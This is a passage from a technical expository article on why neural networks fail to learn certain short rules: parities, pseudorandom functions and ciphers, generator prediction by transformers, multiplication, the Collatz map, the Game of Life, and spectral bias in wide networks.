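The theorem is also narrow. Its proof requires the distribution of the weights to look almost the same in every direction throughout training, which is why it uses this particular loss and noise. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir can handle only a single hidden unit. They don't cover deeper networks or ordinary SGD, whose noise depends on the weights. They conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of networks, but identifying that class is still an open problem.

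Results for a different kind of network support the view that flatness is the obstacle. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs along a tree by learned multiplications. These networks can express every parity. For any target the network can express, a local minimum is also a global one if its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. But for the parity of all n input bits, there is a point where the network gives the same output for every input, and moving a small distance δ away lowers the loss by at most a constant times δ^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and δ = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. This result is only suggestive, because tree tensor networks aren't standard networks and Furman and colleagues don't prove that training gets stuck near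 that point.

### Starting weights of +1 and −1

Changing only the distribution of the starting weights can determine whether a network learns the full parity. In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), the network learns it when each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random.

This helps because each unit's weighted sum determines the full parity before training. Let r be the list of one unit's weights, and let m be the number of positions where the input x differs from r. The weighted sum is n − 2m, and the full parity of x is (−1)ᵐ times the product of the entries of r, which is a fixed sign. Training only has to combine many such units with the right output weights, and a single step on the exact average gradient is enough. With Gaussian weights, each disagreement changes the sum by a different amount, so the sum no longer depends only on m.

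The proof needs on the order of n⁴ ordinary hidden units, or n² if the units have a maximum output. It extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, but then it needs more units, about n⁶ ordinary ones when one or two bits are missing. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian weights and the same kind of training, accuracy stays exponentially close to 50% for every parity over at least half of the bits, unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in n.

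Their negative result uses a quantity called gradient alignment, the expected squared distance between the gradient on the real labels and the gradient on random labels. If this is at most ε at the starting weights, and remains so when Gaussian noise blurs them, then

accuracy ≤ ½ + T√ε / (2τ),

where τ is the size of the gradient noise. Unlike the bounds for hidden parities, this one applies to a single target and needs no family of alternatives. It covers any network with a linear output layer, but only for the same loss that Shoshani and Shamir use.

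Experiments suggest that the success with ±1 weights is fragile. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits, using SGD and the hinge loss. When they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 or 0.2 to the ±1 weights, the network still learned to some extent, but accuracy fell as the noise grew. At 100 bits and above, even those amounts prevented learning. Setting a random portion of the weights to zero also prevented learning, as did drawing them from −2, −1, 1 and 2. For parities over 3 or 5 of the 50 bits, the choice among ±1, perturbed and Gaussian weights made no significant difference. The hard part of learning these parities is finding the relevant bits, and ±1 weights contain no information about which ones they are.

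### What "networks cannot learn parity" means

Ordinary networks that start from generic random weights don't learn parities over many bits in any feasible number of gradient steps. For the full parity, the proofs cover noisy gradient descent on shallow networks, but the evidence for ordinary SGD on deeper networks is experimental. The claim is false for networks in general, because a network designed for the task or a lucky choice of starting weights can succeed.

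The full parity is also an exception to the pattern among hidden parities, where those with longer descriptions were harder to learn. Specifying the full parity on 50 bits takes about 6 bits beyond the fixed code, and networks with Gaussian weights fail to learn it. The parities over 4 of 30 bits that Barak and colleagues' networks learned take about 15 bits. This difference is small enough that another programming language could reverse it, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter functions are harder to learn. But a network doesn't find the full parity easier to learn just because "all of them" is a shorter description than a list of four positions.

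## Why can no efficient learner learn a pseudorandom function?

Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity in a fraction of a second, so a better learner than gradient descent might avoid the failures described so far. No efficient learner seems to exist for pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers designed to have short, fast programs but unpredictable outputs. As far as anyone knows, nobody without the secret key can predict those outputs better than a coin flip in any feasible amount of time.

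A pseudorandom function is a program F that takes a key u and an input x and quickly returns an output, here a single bit. Someone draws the key at random and keeps it secret. A tester who knows the program but not the key can ask for the output on any inputs. The tester must then decide whether the answers came from F or from a random function, which has an independent coin flip for each input. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) define F as pseudorandom if

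|chance of answering "F" when given F − chance of answering "F" when given a random function| < δ(n)

for every tester whose running time is polynomial in the key length n, and for every δ(n) that is one over a polynomial. (Their version asks for this at infinitely many key lengths, while cryptographers usually want it at all sufficiently large ones.)

A hidden parity also has a secret key, its subset, but it fails this test. With bits written as zeros and ones, let x ⊕ y be the string that has a one wherever x and y differ. For any parity, the labels of x, y and x ⊕ y add up to an even number. For a random function this happens only half the time, so twenty such triples distinguish a parity from a random function with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. Gaussian elimination uses the same structure.

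### Building a pseudorandom function from a generator

In 1984, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator. Their construction uses a generator G that doubles the length of its random seed s. We write G₀(s) for the left half of the output and G₁(s) for the right half.

Now picture a binary tree with the key u at the top. Below a node that holds s, the left child holds G₀(s) and the right child holds G₁(s). The input gives directions for walking down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, and the function returns the first bit of the string at the end of the path. For the input 011, for example,

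F(u, 011) = first bit of G₁(G₁(G₀(u))).

With 100-bit inputs the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, but computing any one output takes only 100 runs of the generator.

We can show that the outputs look random by replacing the strings below the key with real coin flips, one level of the tree at a time from the top. This turns F into a random function in n steps, one for each level. Each step swaps pairs of strings made by G for pairs made by coin flips, and a tester who asks q questions meets at most q of those pairs per level. So if no efficient test tells one output of G from coin flips with an advantage above ε, no efficient tester tells F from a random function with an advantage above nqε. For 100 levels and a million questions, an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ keeps the tester's advantage to at most 1%.

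### Turning a learner into a test

Suppose that some efficient learner could study labeled examples of F, with the key unknown, and return a predictor that is right on 51% of new inputs. A tester could then use it as follows:

1. Draw random inputs, ask for their outputs, and train the learner on them.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh inputs and ask for their outputs too.
3. Answer "F" if the predictor gets more than 50.5% of the fresh outputs right, and "random" otherwise.

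If the answers come from F, the predictor scores below 50.5% with a probability below 1%. If they come from a random function, the fresh outputs are coin flips independent of the training data, because with 100-bit inputs and any realistic sample, the fresh inputs almost certainly don't repeat the training inputs. The predictor then averages 50% and scores above 50.5% with a probability below 1%. The tester can therefore nearly always tell F from a random function, which contradicts the assumption that F is pseudorandom. A smaller edge over 50% leads to the same contradiction, because the tester can use more fresh inputs to detect it.

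The argument requires only that the learner be efficient, so it applies to networks of every architecture and initialization, including the specially built networks on which SGD can run any efficient algorithm. It also applies to language models that write candidate programs and, because the tester can choose the inputs, to learners that pick their own examples. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard mathematical definition of learning from examples in a 1984 paper. He noted there that the construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali implies that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable.

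Functions that don't look like ciphers can also be hard to learn. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows this for DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and not x₅)". It uses the same kind of test, with a cutoff of 20% errors, and assumes that secure generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. If so, no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas with nᵉ terms on n-bit inputs, however small the constant e > 0, even when the input bits are independent of each other. A network with one hidden layer can express such a formula with one hidden unit per term.

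### Short, fast and still out of reach

For a concrete case, take AES, a standard cipher that scrambles a 128-bit input under a 128-bit key, and let F(u, x) be the first bit of the scrambled result. The description consists of the AES program, which is short and public, plus 128 bits for the key. This function has a lot in common with a hidden parity on 128 bits:

| | Hidden parity on 128 bits | First bit of AES with a hidden key |
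|---|---|---|
| Bits to specify beyond the fixed code | 128 | 128 |
| Random examples that single out the answer with 99% confidence | 135 | about 135 |
| Gradient descent from ordinary random weights | Near 50% on new inputs | Near 50% on new inputs, if AES is secure |
| Best known method | Gaussian elimination, a fraction of a second | Little better than trying every key, about 10²² years at a billion keys per second |

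(The figure of 135 for AES assumes that a wrong key agrees with the right one on about half of all inputs.)

AES performs a fixed sequence of simple operations on bits, and a network with a few units for each operation can reproduce it, so expressibility isn't what prevents learning. A big enough network can also memorize its training labels, but that doesn't help it predict the labels of new inputs.

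Description length doesn't include running time, but counting it would make almost no difference here. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a million steps would add only 20 bits. A hard time limit wouldn't exclude AES either, because computers run it billions of times a day.

So the function is simple, even by measures that count running time. Checking a proposed key is easy, since it only requires running the program on a few hundred examples and comparing the outputs, but finding the key takes a long time. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) makes the same observation about pseudorandom generators, whose output has low complexity that nobody can see until someone reveals the seed. The exhaustive search through programs described earlier would predict AES correctly after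 a modest number of examples, but no efficient learner can imitate that search in general, however much data it has.

As with hidden parities, the guarantee applies only to random keys. The theory doesn't rule out learning the function when the key is a known string, such as 128 zeros, or when the function is fixed and has no key, such as the hash function SHA-256. It would be very surprising if an ordinary network learned the function more easily with the all-zeros key than with a random one, but cryptography alone doesn't prove that this can't happen.

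### What a good model of pseudorandom data looks like

The same facts have a version for networks that model strings, as language models do, instead of labeling inputs. Finzi and colleagues state it by splitting the information in data into two parts. Let X be a random string of n bits, and let a model be a program P that can both draw samples and compute the probability P(x) of any given string x within a time limit. A code based on P can record x in about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The cost of describing the data through P is then

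length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the model that makes this total smallest. It is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited time can extract. The other term in the total is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such an observer.

This gives an exact form to their result that a secure generator's output looks almost entirely random to such an observer. If the output has n bits, ε bounds the advantage of any efficient test and c is a constant, then

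n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε.

If a generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output and nε is negligible, the best efficient model still needs about a million bits to record any output string, even though a short, fast program plus the 128-bit seed reproduces it exactly. Finzi and colleagues give the everyday example of JAX, a numerical library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

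The lower bound holds because an efficient model that regularly saved many bits on the generator's output could be used to distinguish that output from real coin flips. On real coin flips, a model saves b or more bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ, so a tester could tell the two apart by measuring the code length. The generator itself isn't such a model because, although it draws samples quickly, computing the probability of a given string would require determining whether any seed produces it.

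The averages in these formulas run over random seeds. For one fixed output string, the optimal model under the definition is the program with the seed written into it, which runs fast and is only slightly longer than 128 bits plus the generator's code. The definition limits how long a model may run but not how long it may take to find one. It gives the intuitively right answer for generators because the model is chosen before the seed is known. Finzi and colleagues note in a footnote that one could instead allow only the models that a given training procedure can reach, which would be closer to learnability.

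A trained network can be treated as an efficient program μ that computes probabilities of strings and gives every string at least some minimum probability, as the output layer of a language model does. Fortnow (2026) proves a result about such programs in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*. According to Fortnow's overview, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), the main result is that if μ models the output of a secure generator at least as well as the uniform distribution does, then μ and the uniform distribution are essentially the same.

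We can see why in a few steps. The uniform distribution needs n bits for every string, so by assumption μ needs at most n bits on average for the generator's outputs. An efficient test can measure this average (the minimum probability keeps rare, extremely long codes from spoiling the measurement), so the average must be nearly the same on real coin flips. But on real coin flips, the average code length is

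n + D(uniform, μ),

where D, the relative entropy, is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. D must therefore be close to zero.

Without the seed, the best efficient model a network can learn from pseudorandom bits gives each next bit a 50% chance of being 1, even though a program of a few hundred lines generated every bit. Fortnow compares this to the way people call a coin toss random because it is too complicated to calculate.

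### What the hardness rests on

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. If P = NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then pseudorandom functions don't exist, because an efficient algorithm could find a key that fits the examples. A proof that they exist would therefore settle P versus NP, which was still open when Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) in November.

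In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. This rules out fully exponential security for functions whose circuits grow only in proportion to the key, but pseudorandom functions need only resist polynomial-time attacks, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithm also doesn't extend to NP problems in general. It poses no practical threat to ciphers, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

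According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Hirahara and Nanashima showed that if one-way functions did not exist, sequences generated by any process with limited running time would be learnable. Their proof uses the ability to invert functions to sample likely continuations of what the learner has seen. So secure cryptography implies that some short, fast programs are unlearnable, and vice versa. If efficient learners could always find the short, fast program that generated their data, modern cryptography would be breakable.

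### Transformers on weaker generators

Many generators in everyday use are not secure, and transformers can learn some of them. The simplest kind is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the previous one:

next x = (a·x + c) mod m.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from many such generators and tested them on values of a and c not seen in training, so the network had to infer the rule from the sequence it was given. It succeeded up to m = 2³² when the modulus m was fixed, and up to 2¹⁶ when the test moduli were also new, a task that needed at least three layers.

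They also worked out how the networks do it. Take m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, and start from 0:

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9.

The sequence's last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1, and its remainders after division by 4 repeat as 0, 3, 2, 1, even though the sequence looks irregular. When m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m values before repeating, the lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. For m = 2,048, a one-layer transformer attended to values 2, 4, 8 or more steps back, copied their low bits, and used the simpler pattern that remained to predict the higher bits. Its accuracy jumped each time the length of the visible sequence reached another power of two.

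A network can therefore make partial progress on this generator, since finding only the pattern in the last bit already lets it predict better than chance. A secure generator rules this out. Finzi and colleagues cite Andrew Yao's 1982 theorem that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance, so a network that learned even one weak pattern would have broken the generator.

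Permuted congruential generators hide the pattern better. They update a hidden state with the same linear rule, but then shift, combine, rotate and cut its bits before outputting them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) still trained transformers to predict several variants, again with unseen values of a and c. In a related experiment, they output only the top bit of a 16-bit linear generator's state, and the network predicted it with 95% accuracy by the 256th number.

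Prediction quickly became harder as the state grew, though. For one permuted variant with modulus m from 2¹⁴ to 2²², the network needed about ½√m numbers as input before its accuracy passed 90%, or 1,024 numbers at m = 2²². For linear generators, the requirement grows only as the fourth root of m. Training on the permuted variant also got harder, and from m = 2²⁰ upward, networks trained directly made almost no progress in 75,000 steps of 512 sequences each. Training succeeded only with a curriculum, in which Tao and Barkeshli started from the weights of a network trained on a smaller modulus and mixed in a few sequences from that modulus early on.

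The default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, is a permuted generator with a 128-bit state. If the square-root law held that far, a transformer would need to see 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion, before it could reliably predict the next one. This is a huge extrapolation from 22 bits, and a different training method might do better. But the generator is not claimed to be cryptographically secure, and its state update is a single line of arithmetic, so short rules can be out of reach for these networks even when cryptography doesn't guarantee it.

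## Which other short rules do trained networks miss in practice?

Parities and ciphers are extreme cases among short programs. Singhal and colleagues, whose transformer memorized 100,000 examples of a 10-sparse parity, tested a wider range of rules in the same study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They took 13 rules with short programs and gave each learner 200 labeled examples. The inputs were 100 bits or 100 decimal digits long, except in one task about graphs. Both labels were equally common, so guessing would average 50% accuracy.

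Singhal and colleagues used three language-model architectures with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. They trained each one from random weights and, separately, fine-tuned its published version, which had already been trained on large amounts of text and code. The table gives the best of these six results for each rule, next to the results of a program search described below.

| Rule | Best trained network | Program search |
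|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 52.2% | 100% |
| Parity of the first 50 bits | 51.3% | 100% |
| Parity of 3 random positions | 54.3% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 random positions | 51.3% | 100% |
| Does the string contain 10101010? | 59.4% | 100% |
| Does it contain another fixed pattern? | 61.5% | 100% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 51.6% | 100% |
| Do its brackets balance? (two kinds of bracket, in code) | 52.7% | 100% |
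| Parity after one step of a cellular automaton | 50.8% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 60.3% | 80.6% |
| Does the graph have many separate pieces? | 65.7% | 96.9% |
| Parity of the input's SHA-256 hash | 51.2% | 50.1% |

On the four plain parities, all six networks scored between 48.6% and 54.3%. Older methods such as decision trees and support vector machines did no better on these.

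Two hundred examples is very little for networks of this size, so the middle column is weak evidence by itself. Barak and colleagues' networks did learn 3-sparse parities, though on at most 30 bits and with a steady supply of new examples. A better test is Singhal and colleagues' run with 100,000 examples, which they repeated for two of the other rules:

| Rule | Test accuracy, length 20 | Length 25 | Length 100 | Guarantee for the shortest matching program |
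|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-sparse parity | 53.9% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 99.5% |
| Cellular automaton parity | 99.9% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 98.5% |
| Primality | 59.8% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 99.2% |

The network got at least 99.8% of its training labels right every time, so what it failed to do was generalize. Singhal and colleagues varied the step size and batch size only in runs with 200 examples, and the larger runs all used a single configuration.

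The cellular automaton replaces each bit xᵢ by xᵢ₋₁ XOR (xᵢ OR xᵢ₊₁), with zeros beyond the ends, and the label is the parity of the new string. This simplifies to the parity of the last bit plus the number of places where a 0 is followed by a 1. When the length n is even, the label's correlation with every parity of the input bits has size 2^(−n/2), or about 10⁻¹⁵ at 100 bits, so no small group of bits is useful for predicting the label. It isn't clear why the network learned this rule at 20 bits but not the 10-sparse parity. Perhaps it helps that the same two-bit check applies at every position.

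### Primality at 60%

A network can reach 60% on primality without anything like a primality test, by recognizing one composite number in five and calling everything else prime. The data included only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the network couldn't use the last digit to spot multiples of 2 or 5. But about a third of the remaining composites are multiples of 3, and checking for those alone would score about 67%, more than the network scored.

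It is less clear what the network used instead. Its accuracy hardly changed between 20 and 100 digits, and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached 61.8% from only 200 examples. Both results suggest that a few digits help distinguish primes from composites. But if both groups are uniform samples, as Singhal and colleagues describe, each digit should have nearly the same distribution in both, so the difference may be an artifact of the data set.

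Primality is also the only one of the three rules that the network may be unable to express. The usual fast test for a 100-digit number does more than 300 squarings in a row, but this transformer has only 24 layers.

### Searching for a program instead

For the program search, Singhal and colleagues gave 100 of the examples to GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI language model that could run code, and asked for a short Python function that explains them. They collected up to five proposals, ran each on the other 100 examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors. The selected function was correct on all 10,000 test inputs for ten of the 13 rules.

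Random guessing would almost never produce a correct program, so the language model can succeed in five tries only if the examples lead it almost directly to the answer.

Searching among programs isn't enough on its own. Singhal and colleagues also ran a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines logical expressions and keeps the ones that fit best. Its building blocks included XOR, from which parities are made, but it still scored between 47% and 54% on the four parities. This makes sense because a partly correct parity fits no better than a wrong one, so selection can't improve it gradually. When GPT-5-Thinking couldn't run code, it solved only the full parity. With code, it solved the 10-sparse parity by elimination. It also tried linear equations on the cellular automaton, and when those failed, it found a rule by counting the changes between 0 and 1.

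GPT-5-Thinking's training data surely also included many solutions to parity, palindromes, balanced brackets and primality, which are standard programming exercises. Shifted primality is more informative because adding 47 makes the program only a few characters longer, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. With five other wordings of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 86.7%.

The SHA-256 rule is another example. It takes about one line of Python, because the standard library includes the hash function, and a learner that guessed that line could check it quickly. *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* (Galanti, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of short structure that a learner could exploit. The paper's other condition for success explains the result better, which is that the language model must give useful candidates a reasonable probability. The outputs of a secure hash look random,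 so nothing in the examples suggests that particular line.

The experiment shows that a learner with the right background can find many short programs from few examples, but not that they are easy to find because they are short. GPT-5-Thinking is a trained network too, but it learned this skill from an enormous amount of human text and code, not from the 200 labels.

### Multiplication

Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes a few lines of code. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let sₖ be the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. Then digit k of the answer is

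cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, with carry rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer network did no better. The outer digits were learned quickly, but the loss never fell on the four digits c₃ to c₆, which depend on many digit pairs and a long chain of carries.

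Unlike the parity network, this one also failed on its training problems, getting only about 1% right, so training didn't find a solution at all. The same two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, so it can express a solution.

A much smaller change also helps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million problems without intermediate steps. When the problems were written in the usual way, accuracy was again 1%. With a space between neighboring digits, three runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%, and nearly all the remaining errors were off by one. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a spare position for working out the next digit, but they haven't yet tested this against other explanations. The function is the same with or without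 spaces, so its description length can't explain the difference.

These results cover only four-digit numbers. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) trained a network with 321 weights on binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and the network then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in every test. The network repeatedly applies the same local update to a grid. However, Wei's design supplies much of the algorithm. The grid starts with every product of two bits already filled in, the training data consist of correct single updates, and an extra input indicates whether each cell's value is even or odd. Five other architectures, including transformers, learned the single updates perfectly but failed to generalize to repeated updates on larger grids.

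### The Collatz map

One short rule starts with an odd number n, repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers to predict the final number directly from n. They used about 300 million random examples with n up to 10¹², and trained a separate network for each number base from 2 to 57.

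Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Converting between bases takes only a little extra code, so these functions have nearly equal description lengths.

The difference comes from the two loops, because how many times each one runs depends on the last binary digits of n. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd. In base 3, every power of the base is odd, so a number is odd exactly when the sum of its digits is odd. Checking this is a parity problem over as many as 26 digits.

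The networks learned one combination of loop lengths at a time. If the first loop runs k times and the second runs k′ times, that combination applies to a fraction 2^(−(k + k′)) of odd numbers. The base-3 network learned only k = k′ = 1, which accounts for its 25% accuracy. The base-11 network also learned k = 2 with k′ = 1, which adds another 12.5%. In most odd bases, around 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a power of two, because the network had halved too few times.

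Here too, training finds parts of the rule that hold on new inputs, but not the whole rule. A good choice of base overcomes most of the problem, but even 99.7% accuracy doesn't show that the network has learned the loops. In base 24, it was wrong on every test number whose first loop runs 11 times or more. Only one odd number in 1,024 has a first loop that long, so these errors barely affect the average accuracy.

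### The Game of Life

A small network can express the rule of the Game of Life, but training rarely finds it. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a grid of live and dead cells. A cell is alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbors, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) built a network with 25 weights that computes this rule perfectly. When they trained the same network from random weights on a million boards, only 3 of 64 runs learned the rule. Making the network three times as wide raised the success rate above half.

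*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) overcomes this problem by changing the hidden units. A cell lives only if its number of live neighbors is neither too low nor too high, so the network's response has to rise and then fall, but an ordinary hidden unit can only rise. Ahmed and Davis replaced it with a quadratic curve whose coefficients are also trained. A network with 34 trainable parameters then learned the rule in all 128 runs, compared with none of 16 runs with ordinary units.

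Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, set a harder problem in which the networks aren't told the rule. The networks saw eight successive states of an 8 × 8 grid, under one of 262,144 possible rules, and had to predict the next eight. On rules absent from training, a standard convolutional network, which scans the grid with small local filters, got 96.3% of cells right but predicted only 18.9% of the sequences without an error. It did only slightly better on rules from its training set (22.6%), so unfamiliar rules weren't the main obstacle.

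Making the network larger didn't reliably help either. A transformer with four layers completed 85.6% of the sequences, but one with eight layers completed only 52.7%. Giving a two-layer transformer each cell's neighborhood from the previous state, along with the cell itself, raised its score from 25.8% to 99.9%, because the network no longer had to learn to match each situation with its outcome.

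These repairs work because each new cell depends on only nine old ones. The update in Singhal and colleagues' cellular automaton task is just as local, but the label is the parity of all 100 new cells. Even with a better way of computing the update, a network would still have to learn that parity.

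## Why do networks learn low-frequency and low-degree functions first?

Networks often learn part of a rule long before the rest, as they did with the outer digits of a product and the low bits of a linear generator. Functions of a single number show the usual order most clearly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units on the sum of ten sine waves, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The waves completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that interval. During training, they measured the strength of each frequency in the network's output as a fraction of its strength in the target.

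The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last. The order stayed the same when amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, although the slowest wave then contributed only a hundredth as much to the squared error as the fastest. Researchers call this spectral bias. With enough training the network fits the fast waves too, so the bias isn't due to an inability to represent them. In a second experiment, random changes to a trained network's weights damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones, so the fast waves seem to need more precisely coordinated weights.

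When the true rule varies slowly across the inputs, spectral bias can protect a network from errors in its training data. Rahaman and colleagues trained the same kind of network to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits, with a wave added to the training labels. A slow wave worsened the network's best score on clean labels, but a fast one hardly affected it because the network learned the digits before it fitted the wave. In a similar run with high-frequency noise, the network matched the clean labels after about 200 steps and only then began to fit the noise. The bias hurts when the true rule, like parity, changes with every flipped bit.

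A network can also fail to learn a function because it can't express it. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows this for two-layer networks without biases, the constants that units normally add to their weighted sums. An ordinary unit with weighted sum z outputs max(z, 0), which equals z/2 + |z|/2. Without biases, the network is therefore a linear function plus a function that stays the same when every input changes sign, so it can't express a wave with three cycles around a circle or the parity x₁x₂x₃. With biases, networks learn odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

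### The kernel of a very wide network

For a very wide network, we can calculate the order in which training fits different functions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, explain the basic idea: with so many weights, each one barely moves from its starting value, so the slopes of the output with respect to the weights stay almost constant. Define

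K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of (slope of f(x) in w) × (slope of f(x′) in w).

This is the network's neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a correction to the output on x′ also changes the output on x. With the squared loss used earlier, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes f(x) by

−η × average over x′ of K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − h(x′)),

where h is the target. If K stays fixed, training is a kind of linear regression, called kernel regression.

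An eigenfunction of K is a function φ that this averaging only rescales. The average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over x′ is then λφ(x), and the number λ is the eigenvalue. If the error f − h contains a multiple of φ, each step multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the fraction left is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−ηλt).

The larger the eigenvalue of a part of the error, the faster training removes it. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves this for sufficiently wide networks. It also shows that when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, lower-degree eigenfunctions are easier to learn.

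### Eigenvalues on strings of bits

When the inputs are uniform random bits, the eigenfunctions are the parities. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) proves this for very wide fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights. For these networks, K(x, x′) depends only on how many positions x and x′ agree in. Let yᵢ = xᵢxᵢ′, which is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. Then K(x, x′) = Φ(y) for a function Φ that doesn't change when we reorder the entries of y.

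Write χ_S(x) for the parity of x over the set S. Since xᵢ′ = xᵢyᵢ, the parity of x′ is the product of the parities of x and y, and therefore

average over x′ of K(x, x′) · χ_S(x′) = χ_S(x) × (average over y of Φ(y) · χ_S(y)).

The last factor is the eigenvalue. Shuffling the positions doesn't affect Φ, so the eigenvalue depends only on k, the number of positions in S. We call it λₖ.

These eigenvalues have a limited total. Setting x′ = x in the expansion of K gives K(x, x) as the sum of all the eigenvalues, because the square of every parity is 1. If we scale the kernel so that K(x, x) = 1, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k positions out of n, then

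C(n, 0)λ₀ + C(n, 1)λ₁ + … + C(n, n)λₙ = 1.

No eigenvalue is negative, since K is a sum of products of slopes. Each term is therefore at most 1, which means that

λₖ ≤ 1 / C(n, k).

For n = 100, this gives:

| Degree k | Number of parities | Upper bound on λₖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 161,700 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

With step size η = 1, training needs at least 1.7 × 10¹³ steps to cut the error on a 10-sparse parity to 37% of its starting value, even with unlimited examples. A much larger step size would make training diverge, which happens when ηλ exceeds 2 for any eigenvalue λ. The constant function's eigenvalue usually approaches a fixed positive number as n grows, so the largest usable step size stays bounded.

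The bound is useless for the full parity. There is only one parity over all 100 bits, so the bound gives only λ₁₀₀ ≤ 1 for its eigenvalue. But Yang and Salman prove that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next, so every parity of even degree has an eigenvalue at least as large as λ₁₀₀. There are 2⁹⁹ such parities and their eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so λ₁₀₀ is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. This agrees with Shoshani and Shamir's lemma about the full parity and Gaussian weights.

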